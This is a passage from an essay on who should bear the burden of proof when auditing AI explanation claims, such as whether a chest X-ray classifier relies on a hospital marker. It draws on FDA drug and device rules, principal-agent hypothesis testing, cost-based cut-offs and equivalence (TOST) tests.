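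T − P = (C − P) − (C − T).

If C − P is at least 2.1 points and C − T is below 1.05, reteplase saves over 1.05 more lives per 100 patients than a placebo. The trial excluded a loss of 1.05 points or more, and the FDA approved the drug. If the upper end of the interval for C − T had been 1.5 points, the trial would have shown that reteplase works but not that it keeps half the benefit. If it had been 2.3 points, the trial would not have shown even that reteplase works.

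The new trial has no placebo group, so it cannot measure streptokinase's benefit over a placebo. The sponsor has to assume that this benefit is the same as in the old trials, which FDA calls the constancy assumption. Suppose that better hospital care had reduced the benefit to 0.8 points. A new drug that was 1.0 point worse than streptokinase could then meet the margin of 1.05 and still do more harm than a placebo. FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart failure drugs. Doctors now prescribe them with other drugs that were not standard during the original trials, so the benefit found in those trials may no longer be there.

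FDA's way of combining errors allows for some failure of the assumption. Suppose the estimate from the old trials has a standard error of 0.3 and the estimate from the new trial has a standard error of 0.4. If the assumption holds, the standard error of the combined estimate is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. FDA's usual method in effect adds the two and gets 0.7, which makes it harder for the drug to pass. The confidence interval for R in the preceding section is similarly conservative, because it adds the whole artifact bound to the sampling error.

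### Why a finding of no difference needs a positive control

Even when a new drug and an old one have nearly the same results in a trial, the trial may not show that the new drug works. Under section 314.126 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". The sponsor therefore has to assess whether the trial could have detected a difference. The FDA has used the same wording for this rule since 1985.

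Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference of a stated size. When a trial has no placebo group, FDA judges its assay sensitivity from past trials, how closely the new trial resembles them, and how well the sponsor ran it. Past trials can't always establish assay sensitivity. Well-run trials of effective drugs for depression, anxiety and pain often fail to distinguish the drugs from a placebo, so showing that a new drug performs similarly to an existing one is weak evidence that the new drug works.

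When a trial is run poorly, for example because patients skip their pills or clinics record symptoms carelessly, the two groups look more alike. This makes it harder for a sponsor to show a difference between them, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help an ineffective drug pass.

A test of the developer's non-reliance claim has the same weakness. If the auditor paints over the marker and the output doesn't change, the classifier may ignore the marker, or the test may be unable to detect reliance on it. For example, a software error could have put the rectangle beside the marker, or an artifact could have shifted the output in the opposite direction and cancelled the effect. Every such fault helps a developer who has to prove non-reliance.

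The auditor should therefore run a positive control that changes the probability by about the margin, because assay sensitivity always refers to an effect of a particular size. Blacking out both lungs is a poor choice if it lowers the probability by 0.50, since a test that detects a change of 0.50 may still miss one of 0.03.

A better control is a copy of the classifier that the developer has trained to use the marker, on films where the marker predicts the diagnosis. If the scanner's software can export true comparison films, the auditor can measure the copy's reliance directly. Suppose it is 0.03, the same as the margin. The auditor then runs the ordinary test on the copy, with the same rectangle and control regions. If the corrected change is close to 0.03, the test can detect reliance of that size, at least in the copy. If it is close to zero, finding no change in the product is not evidence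 that the product ignores the marker.

This control also assumes constancy, in that the product must react to painted films much as the copy does. The auditor can make this assumption more plausible by using several copies with the product's design and most of its training data. Drug sponsors often have to rely on historical data because a placebo group would be unethical. Running a positive control on stored films puts no patient at risk, so an auditor has little excuse for leaving it out.

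### Two routes for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers also bear the burden of proof. Under section 860.7 of the federal device regulations, they must provide "valid scientific evidence" that gives reasonable assurance that their device is safe and effective. The regulation accepts a wider range of evidence than the drug rules do, including partially controlled studies and well-documented case histories, but it excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions.

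What a device manufacturer must prove depends mainly on the device's risk. Devices in the highest class, such as replacement heart valves, generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective. Most medium-risk devices need only 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer can often do this without a clinical trial.

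Clearance saves manufacturers from proving again what is already known about a familiar technology. But FDA may never have examined the predicate for safety and effectiveness, because the predicate may also have been cleared or may have reached the market before the device law of 1976. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that clearance focused on equivalence, not safety, and took FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that clearance could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. The committee did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe, and FDA kept the process. One of the critics' main examples is a metal hip made by DePuy. It reached the US market by clearance without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010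 because too many patients needed further surgery.

Small losses can also add up. If each of five successive devices is one percentage point less accurate than its predicate, every comparison looks close, but the fifth device is five points less accurate than the original.

A developer could defend an explanation in the same way, by showing that the heat maps for a new version of the classifier match those for the old one. But if nobody ever tested the old heat maps, both sets may be wrong, just as two similar drugs may both be ineffective. FDA has put software that flags urgent X-rays in the middle risk class, so a classifier like the one in the example would probably need clearance. Clearance would require evidence about the classifier's performance, but good performance doesn't show that an explanation is true.

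### Dietary supplements, where the government must prove harm

American law takes the opposite approach to dietary supplements, whose sellers don't have to show beforehand that their products work. A 1994 amendment, now 21 U.S.C. § 342(f), makes a supplement illegal if it presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury when people use it as the label suggests. In any court proceeding on this point, the United States bears the burden of proof on each element.

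Ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, shows how slow regulation can be when the regulator must prove harm. The FDA proposed restrictions in 1997, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. It banned the products in 2004, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2006. A drug with the same evidence against it and no proof of benefit would not have reached the market.

| Product | What must be shown | Who must show it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
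|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Safety and effectiveness | Sponsor | Not sold |
| High-risk device | Safety and effectiveness | Manufacturer | Not sold |
| Device seeking clearance | Equivalence to a predicate | Manufacturer | Not cleared |
| Dietary supplement | Significant or unreasonable risk | Government | Stays on sale |

The last row has an exception for ingredients that were not on the market before October 1994. The government still bears the burden of proof for these, but it only has to show that there is too little information to provide reasonable assurance of safety. This is much easier than proving harm, because missing evidence counts against the seller. A rule that assigns the burden of proof therefore also has to specify what must be proved.

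An explanation that a developer publishes without an audit is in much the same position as a supplement. Customers may rely on it until somebody shows that it is false, and they rarely have the model access they would need to show this themselves.

### Rules for AI explanations

A few regulators have begun to write rules about explanations, though mostly about providing them. The most specific is PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft on using AI to make medicines. PIC/S, an international association of the authorities that inspect medicine factories, wrote it with European regulators. The draft applies to critical uses, those that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that inspects vials and rejects the faulty ones.

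Clause 8.1 of the draft calls for manufacturers to record the features that contributed to each decision during testing. Where applicable, they should use heat maps or attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. Under clause 8.2, someone must review those features before approving the test results, to make sure the model relies on appropriate ones. Neither clause requires a test of whether the attributions accurately describe the model.

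The rules on performance are much stricter than those on explanations. Before testing the model, the manufacturer must choose its measures and set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The test data must be independent of the training data, and the manufacturer must justify any departure from the test plan. A reviewer who relies on explanations could approve a model that inspects vials because its heat maps highlight cracks in the glass, even if the model reacts to the lighting. This is a realistic danger, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP scores were often close to useless for detecting which features a model was sensitive to.

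Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes how human review of AI output can fail in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing faults. The tool had learned from a site that makes sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". Those words didn't appear at a packaging site, so it rated every fault there as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. Staff approved the ratings one by one because each looked plausible, and found the pattern only when they compared several months of results.

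The draft of Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. EMA said in February 2026 that it expected a final text by the end of the year, but the annex was still a draft in early November. It covers only models that stay fixed in use and always return the same output for the same input, and it rules out large language models for critical uses. These limits may change, since EMA asked experts at a workshop in the summer of 2026 how the annex could accommodate adaptive and generative models, as described in its *Good manufacturing practice*.

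In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance on AI models that sponsors use to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. In its seven steps, the sponsor defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on how serious a wrong decision would be, and a riskier model needs stronger evidence. If the evidence falls short, the sponsor can give the model a smaller role and rely more on other evidence. The draft doesn't cover devices such as the chest classifier, but auditors could borrow its approach. A heat map that a radiologist glances at after making a diagnosis needs less support than one that a hospital uses to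 justify trusting the classifier with a new group of patients.

An explanation can even exempt software from device regulation. The statute behind FDA's final guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The CITI Program, a research training organisation, lists the four criteria it must meet. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images, so the chest classifier remains a device however well its developer explains it.

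Software that meets all four criteria is not subject to the device rules on evidence, partly because the clinician is supposed to check its reasoning. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA's recommended disclosures include the intended use, the patients, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A clinician can use these to judge whether a recommendation is reasonable, but not whether the reasons given for it are the ones that produced it. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that FDA doubts whether clinicians can check the software's reasoning when a decision is urgent, and that the guidance does not address AI.

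British regulators have a similar gap. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, cites a standard that defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand. Under the standard, explanations should include feature weightings where possible, but people can understand weightings that are wrong.

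### How far the comparison carries over

AI explanations resemble drugs in ways that matter for the burden of proof. A patient can't tell from recovering whether the drug was responsible, just as a hospital can't tell from accurate predictions whether the explanation is true. The AI developer, like a drug sponsor, has the product and the data and profits from a favourable verdict, while others suffer if it is wrong. Economists have modelled drug approval in these terms.

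But drug regulators have an outcome that nearly everyone accepts. The FDA prefers to measure how patients feel, function or survive. If a sponsor wants to use a substitute, such as a blood test, it needs evidence that changes in the substitute predict changes in those outcomes. Auditors have no such agreed outcome, as the conflicting rankings from infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness showed. The measured change D is best treated as a substitute for R, and the positive and negative controls are the evidence that it is a good one. The parties also have to agree on the claim before the test. Otherwise, a developer who loses on one measure can switch to another.

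Prasad and Makary's financial argument against a second trial has little force in an audit, where a second test needs only a few hours of computing. The auditor can also test the same film with and without its marker, whereas most drug trials compare different patients. An auditor therefore has little reason to accept a single perturbation test, and FDA's preference for trials with different designs suggests that the second test should differ in design from the first. If the first test masked parts of each film with black rectangles, swapping the markers would add more evidence than masking another thousand films, because a swap is unlikely to introduce the same artifact. However, because these tests are so quick to run, a developer can easily run many and report the best result.

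The biggest difference is that a developer can change a model after it fails, whereas a sponsor who changes a molecule has a different drug. Retraining can be a good result if it removes the reliance on the marker. But the developer could train the classifier on films with black rectangles over the markers, and it might learn to identify the hospital from the scanner's contrast whenever a rectangle is present. Its output would then stay the same when the auditor covers the marker, but would still change if the auditor swapped in another hospital's marker. Training on films with rectangles is also one way to reduce the artifact, so an auditor can't just forbid it. The auditor can keep one type of alteration secret until the weights are fixed, and should repeat the positive control with copies of the new version after any retraining.

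## Deciding who must prove the claim and setting the error rates

Lawmakers decided long ago who has to prove what about drugs, devices and supplements. Hardly any rule does the same for AI explanations, so auditors and buyers have to choose the null hypothesis themselves. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare this choice to a legal presumption. They write g(f) for the amount by which a model f exceeds what a rule allows, so the model complies when g(f) is zero or less. The auditor can start from either of two nulls:

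presumption of compliance: g(f) ≤ 0

presumption of non-compliance: g(f) > 0

If the law presumes that a company complies, a lack of evidence works in the company's favour, so it has no reason to disclose anything. Presuming non-compliance gives it a reason to disclose, because a lack of evidence then counts against it. Cen and Alur presume compliance in the rest of their paper, but suggest that the law could presume non-compliance where the auditor would otherwise have too much to prove.

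For an explanation, g depends on the claim. If the developer says the classifier ignores the marker, g is the size of the reliance minus the margin m₁. If the developer says it reads the lungs, g is the margin m₂ minus the reliance. Presuming that the developer is wrong therefore means presuming heavy reliance on the marker but little on the lungs. An auditor who uses the usual research null, that a feature has no effect, for both claims places the burden on the developer for the lungs but on the auditor for the marker, perhaps without noticing.

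Cen and Alur also compare the error rate an auditor will tolerate to leniency. A burden of proof can be light or heavy, so the auditor has to decide both who bears it and how much evidence is enough.

### Grounds for putting the burden on the developer

A false pass on the marker claim usually does more harm than a false rejection, because it can go unnoticed for years, whereas a developer whose true claim is rejected can return with better evidence. But a false rejection can do more harm at a clinic with no radiologist on duty at night. The clinic may have nothing better than the classifier, so rejecting a sound classifier would delay patients' diagnoses.

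The developer can also resolve the doubt more easily. It can train copies of the model on films with shuffled markers, which an outside auditor usually can't do, and its engineers know whether any of the training films had a painted corner.

Much of this depends on the auditor's access. Cen and Alur discuss four kinds. An auditor with the training data can see how strongly the marker predicts pneumonia. The training procedure shows whether the classifier was trained on painted films. The model's structure can occasionally settle the matter, even without the weights. If the software crops the corners off every film before the network receives it, the network cannot use a marker there. A perturbation test requires the trained model. Cen and Alur consider access to the trained model the most flexible and least ambiguous kind, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave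 differently.

They also argue that querying a model shows how it would behave in practice, whereas human staff may change their behaviour when someone audits them. This is true of ordinary films, but the classifier wouldn't receive a painted film in practice. Developers can build models that behave differently on altered inputs, which is another reason not to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

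The developer also chose to make the claim and profits if the claim passes the audit. This gives it a motive to stop investigating once the results are favourable, and requiring it to prove the claim counteracts that motive.

These considerations don't always favour the same party. If anyone can download the model and its training data, an outsider can run the same tests at a similar cost, so access is no longer a reason to put the burden on the developer. A competitor that announces that the classifier relies on the marker should bring the evidence, because it made the claim and stands to gain from it. A hospital that has retrained the classifier on its own films may know more about that version than the original developer does.

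### Objections and intermediate rules

Putting the burden of proof on developers may drive small companies out of the market while barely affecting large ones, because an audit costs about as much for a product that earns $200,000 as for one that earns $200 million. Developers will also fail to prove some true claims.

A developer who expects to fail an audit may also stop offering explanations. If only companies that publish an explanation face an audit, publishing none becomes the safest choice, and hospitals end up with unexplained classifiers. US lenders can't do this, because they must give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender that can't establish its reasons has to use a model it can explain.

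When a claim fails an audit because the evidence is inconclusive, it is unproved but may still be true. The hospital can still buy the classifier for its measured accuracy and treat the explanation as unverified. The developer can also make a weaker claim, with a larger margin. Buyers can require an explanation in the contract so that developers gain no advantage by not offering one.

Cen and Alur suggest different access requirements for companies of different sizes. This makes audits cheaper for small developers, but a false explanation from a small company can harm a patient as much as one from a large company. Reducing the cost of proof is better than lowering the standard. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a regulator that pays part of the cost of testing, because society also benefits when an effective product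 reaches the market and the company's own gain may be too small to cover the tests.

The burden can also shift during the audit, as it does under a rule Congress wrote into employment discrimination law in 1991. An employee first shows that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

For the marker claim, the auditor could begin by swapping markers on a few dozen films. The developer would have to prove that reliance is below the margin only if the output changed noticeably. Suppose that this first test flags 60 percent of false claims and 20 percent of true ones, and that the developer's proof then succeeds for 5 percent of the flagged false claims and 80 percent of the flagged true ones. The error rates are

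false passes = 40% + (60% × 5%) = 43%

false rejections = 20% × 20% = 4%.

When the burden shifts to developers only after a first test flags their claims, most developers with true claims never have to prove anything. But false claims that the first test misses account for 40 of the 43 percentage points of false passes. The auditor can reduce false passes by flagging claims more readily. If the first test flags 95 percent of false claims and 60 percent of true ones, false passes fall to about 10 percent and false rejections rise to 12 percent.

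The presumption could also depend on disclosure. The auditor would presume the claim is true if the developer supplies the model, the training data and several copies of the model trained on shuffled markers, and false if the developer withholds them. The developer would still have a reason to disclose but would not have to prove the whole claim. This rule works only if the auditor can use those materials to detect reliance, so the audit still needs a positive control.

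### Setting the cut-off from the costs of each error

A presumption determines who wins when there is no evidence, but not how much evidence should overturn it. The auditor can set that threshold by comparing the harm of wrongly overturning the presumption with the harm of wrongly keeping it.

Take the claim that the classifier's reliance on the marker is below m = 0.07, with an artifact bound of a = 0.03, and for simplicity ignore negative reliance. The hardest false claim to catch is one where reliance is exactly 0.07 and an artifact of −0.03 hides part of it, which makes the average corrected change 0.04. A classifier that ignores the marker can produce an average change as high as 0.03, all of it artifact. The test has to distinguish averages that are 0.01 apart. With 400 films and a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error is 0.004, so the averages are 2.5 standard errors apart.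 In general, this distance is

d = (m − 2a) / s,

where s is the standard error.

Let Z be the number of standard errors by which the measured change falls below 0.04. Z averages 0 for the hardest false claim and d for the classifier that ignores the marker. The claim passes if Z is above a cut-off t, so

false-pass rate = 1 − Φ(t)

false-rejection rate = Φ(t − d).

The best cut-off depends on how likely each error is to arise and how much it costs. Let

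k = (probability that the claim is false × cost of a false pass) / (probability that it is true × cost of a false rejection).

If a third of such claims are false and a false pass costs ten times as much as a false rejection, k = (1/3 × 10) / (2/3 × 1) = 5. The expected cost is then proportional to

k[1 − Φ(t)] + Φ(t − d).

Raising t reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where the two changes balance, which happens when

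k · exp(−t²/2) = exp(−(t − d)²/2).

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = d/2 + ln(k)/d.

The cut-off is halfway between the two averages when k is 1, and the claim needs stronger evidence as k rises. The table applies the formula to the chest films.

| Films | d | k | Cut-off t | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.89 | 2.9% | 27% |
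| 1,024 | 4 | 5 | 2.40 | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.47 | 0.03% | More than 99.8% |

With 400 films and k = 5, the claim passes if the corrected change is below 0.04 − 1.89 × 0.004, or about 0.032. With 16 films, the same k makes the auditor refuse nearly every true claim, while k = 1/5 would make the auditor accept more than 99.8 percent of false ones. A test this weak almost always gives the presumed answer, whether or not the claim is true, and the total variation bound shows that no other cut-off would fix this. When the margin is no more than twice the artifact bound, d is zero or negative, and no cut-off can protect against both of the hardest cases.

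The formula also shows that a fixed significance level implies a different weighting of the two errors as d changes. A 5 percent false-pass rate puts the cut-off at 1.645, which is optimal at d = 2.5 if k is about 2.7. At d = 4, it is optimal only if k is about 0.24, which weights a false rejection about four times as heavily as a false pass. An auditor who keeps the 5 percent level while adding films therefore uses the extra evidence almost entirely to protect the developer from false rejections.

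People will disagree about k, but an error in k matters less when the test is strong, because doubling k raises the cut-off by 0.69/d. At d = 2.5, going from k = 5 to k = 10 lowers false passes from 2.9 to 1.5 percent and raises false rejections from 27 to 37 percent.

The value of k should also change after a verdict. With 400 films and k = 5, a false claim passes 2.9 percent of the time and a true one 73 percent of the time. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.029/0.73, or 0.04, so k falls from 5 to 0.2. The burden of proof can then reasonably fall on anyone who later challenges the claim. The challenger should use a different alteration from the one used in the first test.

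Economists have applied this kind of reasoning to drug approval. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the significance level that minimises the expected loss from approval decisions. They used American data on the burden of disease to weigh approving an ineffective drug against rejecting an effective one. In the working-paper version, the best level is 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, used as an example of a terminal illness with no existing therapy, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, compared with the standard 2.5 percent for both. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, used the same approach for medical devices.

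The clinic with no radiologist at night resembles the pancreatic cancer case because it has no good alternative and loses more from a false rejection. But auditors don't have data comparable to the disease data for calculating the harm of a false explanation. Their k is a judgement, and they should publish it with their reasons so that others can repeat the calculation with a different value.

### Developers who know that their claim is false

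The calculation so far treats the share of false claims as fixed. In practice it depends on the test, because developers decide whether to apply. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a company that can pay $10 million for a drug trial in which an ineffective drug has a 5 percent chance of success and an effective one an 80 percent chance. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective can expect revenue of $5 million and a net loss of $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval brings in $1 billion and the test stays the same, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it applies. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of the approved drugs will then be ineffective.

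To deter a party who knows that its claim is false, the regulator needs

false-pass rate × reward for passing ≤ cost of applying.

Bates and colleagues call a rule that satisfies this condition incentive-aligned. They prove that when a regulator has no idea how many applicants are ineffective, a rule gives the best worst-case result if and only if it is incentive-aligned.

Bates and colleagues let the regulator cap a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence, measured by an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If the cap equals the cost of applying times the e-value, a company with an ineffective drug can't expect to profit. A hospital group could use the same idea in a contract. If a $50,000 audit produced an e-value of 20, the group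 could let the developer earn up to $1 million, then extend the contract as more evidence arrived.

Bates and colleagues compared three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, each with a total trial cost of $50 million. The standard version requires two successful trials. The second requires one trial at a stricter level. The third approves a drug if either of two trials succeeds, which is looser than the FDA's typical practice. The table gives the expected profit from seeking approval for a placebo.

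| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One strict trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | About $0 | $450 million |
| Either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

Requiring two trials deters companies from seeking approval for a placebo unless it would be one of the most profitable drugs ever sold. By the same arithmetic, a single $50 million trial at the usual 2.5 percent level no longer deters them once approval is worth more than $2 billion, unless the FDA's demand for confirmatory evidence makes up the difference. Isakov and colleagues proposed higher levels without modeling how companies would respond, and Bates and colleagues worry that levels that high would encourage trials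 of unpromising drugs. The economist Aleksey Tetenov concluded in 2016 that levels of up to 15 percent would still deter trials of an ineffective drug of average profitability. Bates and colleagues found weaker deterrence because they considered unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs.

They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and the reluctance of insurers to pay for a drug with marginal evidence. It also assumes that the company knows whether its drug works, which is seldom true. That assumption fits AI developers better, because a developer can test its own classifier before applying, with far better access than the auditor will have, and may know that the claim is false.

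Audits are also cheap compared with the sales that depend on them. If an audit costs the developer $50,000 and a pass is worth $5 million, a false-pass rate above 50,000/5,000,000, or 1 percent, makes false claims profitable on average. The 2.9 percent from the cost calculation is therefore too high. Lowering it to 1 percent with 400 films raises the false-rejection rate from 27 to 43 percent, but with 1,024 films that rate would be only about 5 percent. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the 2.9 percent rate and require a deposit that the developer loses if the claim fails. A deposit of about $98,000 would make false claims unprofitable. This is harsh on honest developers, who would lose the deposit whenever a true claim failed.

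#### Extensions since 2024

A rule that only just satisfies the condition deters developers who are certain that their claim is false, but not those who are nearly certain. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, calculated how many of the approved products could then be ineffective. Let τ be the false-pass rate and c the cost of applying divided by the reward. For applicants who care only about expected profit and know what the reward will be, the share of approvals that are false is at most

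(τ/c) × (1 − c)/(1 − τ).

With c at 1 percent, a false-pass rate of 1 percent gives a limit of 100 percent, which offers no protection. A rate of 0.1 percent lowers the limit to about 10 percent. The auditor doesn't need to know how many developers have false claims, because a developer that pays to apply shows some confidence in its claim. Shi, Bates and Wainwright also allow for uncertain rewards and for companies that dislike risk, which are less likely to apply with a doubtful product.

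A significance level can also be too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let companies choose the size of their trials and count it as an error when a company with an effective product never applies. They prove that below a critical significance level, no company with an ineffective product applies. Lowering the level further can't reduce false approvals, but it keeps out effective products with low revenue. Using rough public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, they found that 5 percent is close to the critical level for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10 and 20 percent.

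Regulators may not notice this loss because they see only the products that apply. In some of Hossain, Chen and Chen's simulations, a looser standard even raised the failure rate among effective products that applied, because it attracted products only slightly better than existing ones. An audit body that tracks only its own refusals could misinterpret such a rise.

The result supports the objection about small developers, but it also suggests that subsidizing their audits carries fairly little risk of attracting false claims. Suppose that a pass is worth $60,000 to a small company and the audit costs $50,000. A company with a true claim has a 73 percent chance of passing, so it expects to receive about $44,000 and doesn't apply. If a public body pays $40,000 of the cost, the company applies. A company with a false claim has a 2.9 percent chance of passing, so it expects to receive about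 $1,700, which is less than the $10,000 it would have to pay. For a product worth $5 million, the same subsidy would only make a false claim more attractive.

An auditor can also offer a choice of terms. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) designs menus in which each option combines a significance level, a fee and a reward, so that a company's choice reveals how confident it is. For the $5 million product and 400 films, suppose a strict option has a false-pass rate of 1 percent and a lenient one has a rate of 2.9 percent and an extra fee of $600,000. The lenient option raises a true claim's chance of passing from 57 to 73 percent. A developer who thinks its claim has a 10 percent chance of being false values the lenient option at about $725,000 more than the strict one before the fee, so it pays the fee. If it thinks the chance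 is 50 percent, the difference is only $445,000 and it takes the strict test.

Shi, Wainwright and Bates prove that a well-designed menu can match the error rates of a regulator who already knows each applicant's confidence, at almost no extra cost to the regulator. When the regulator can't adjust the rewards, the test limits what applicants will reveal. Auditors are in this position because the market sets what a pass is worth. Fees as large as the one in this example would also exclude many small companies.

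The original theory mainly concerns a single round of evidence. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend it to applicants who gather evidence over time and stop when they like, and show which contracts still deter those with false claims. They also cite work by Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar on contracts that protect customers of AI services from providers that secretly substitute a worse model. Like a hospital given an explanation, these customers have to infer from the outputs what they are being sold, while the provider already knows.

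### Choosing the null and the error rates for a claim

The auditor now has two upper limits on the false-pass rate. One comes from the costs of the errors, and the other is the cost of applying divided by the reward. The lower limit applies, though a deposit or a smaller contract can raise the second.

The table gives the null and the error rates, based on the harm each error does, for several kinds of claim. In the last two columns, the false-pass rate comes first and the false-rejection rate second. The values of k are illustrative judgements. A false pass does the most harm when a hospital uses an explanation to justify trusting the classifier with new patients. A false reason in a credit refusal wastes an appeal, but the applicant can apply elsewhere. When a radiologist sees a heat map only after making a diagnosis, neither error does much harm, so there is little reason to favour either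 side.

| Claim and use | k | Null hypothesis | Error rates at d = 2.5 | Error rates at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier ignores the marker, and a hospital will rely on this for new patients | 20 | Reliance on the marker is at least m₁ | 0.7% and 48% | 0.3% and 11% |
| The classifier reads the lungs, and a hospital will rely on this for new patients | 20 | Reliance on the lungs is below m₂ | 0.7% and 48% | 0.3% and 11% |
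| A stated factor lowered an applicant's credit score | 5 | Reliance on the factor is below m₂ | 2.9% and 27% | 0.8% and 5.5% |
| A heat map that a radiologist sees after making a diagnosis is accurate | 1 | Either, with the cut-off halfway | 10.6% and 10.6% | 2.3% and 2.3% |
| The classifier ignores the marker, and an outsider challenges this after it has passed an audit | 0.2 | Reliance on the marker is below m₁ | 27% and 2.9% | 5.5% and 0.8% |

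## Testing for equivalence and choosing the margin

When the developer has to prove that the classifier ignores the marker, the null hypothesis is that reliance is at least the margin, m. Testing the null that reliance is zero, and accepting the developer's claim if the result is not statistically significant, moves the burden of proof to the auditor. The developer can then pass simply because the test was too small to detect reliance.

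Suppose the margin is 0.05 and true reliance is 0.08, so the claim is false. Assume also that the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.2 across films, which is larger than in the earlier examples, and that for now there is no artifact. The table shows how often a two-sided test at the 5 percent level fails to detect the reliance.

| Films | Standard error | Chance of no significant difference |
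|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.067 | 78% |
| 25 | 0.040 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 2% |

A developer with this classifier does best by testing as few films as possible. But a careful developer who tests a good classifier on 10,000 films will find a significant difference 71 percent of the time when reliance is only 0.005, which is far too little to matter.

A non-significant result also leaves too many possibilities open. If 25 films give an average change of 0.03, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.11, so the data are compatible both with no reliance and with twice the margin. In slides for a food safety workshop, van der Voet (2019) points out that limited data can never prove a difference is exactly zero. Such data can only show that the difference is small enough, which requires a test designed for that purpose.

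### Two one-sided tests

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The standard version is the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure. For a non-reliance claim, the auditor carries it out as follows.

1. Fix m before collecting the data.
2. Test the null that reliance is −m or lower. Reject it if (estimate + m) / standard error is above 1.645.
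3. Test the null that reliance is m or higher. Reject it if (m − estimate) / standard error is above 1.645.
4. Accept the claim only if both tests reject.

Suppose that 100 films give an estimate of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, and m is 0.05. The two ratios are 3.0 and 2.0, so the claim passes. If 25 films give the same estimate, the standard error is 0.04, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.0, and the claim fails. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, here 0.02 with 100 films and 0.16 with 25. (With few films, the cut-off should come from Student's t distribution, which gives 1.71 instead of 1.645 for 25 films.)

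The auditor can run each test at the 5 percent level, without the stricter level that running two tests usually requires. Reliance can't be both below −m and above m, so at most one of the two nulls is true. A false claim passes only if the auditor rejects the true null, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

The procedure gives the same result as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each end allows a 5 percent error rate. In the example, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04 with 100 films and from −0.06 to 0.08 with 25.

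Small studies no longer have an advantage. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05, no claim can pass on fewer than 44 films, because the interval is wider than the space between the margins. The classifier with reliance of 0.08 therefore never passes on 9 or 25 films, and passes less than 0.1 percent of the time on 100. A classifier that ignores the marker passes 61 percent of the time on 100 films, and its developer can raise that rate by testing on more films.

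### How generic drugs came to need a test of equivalence

Drug regulators once used something close to the shortcut. A company that makes a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials. Instead it shows bioequivalence, usually by giving volunteers both products on separate occasions and comparing the drug's total and peak concentrations in their blood.

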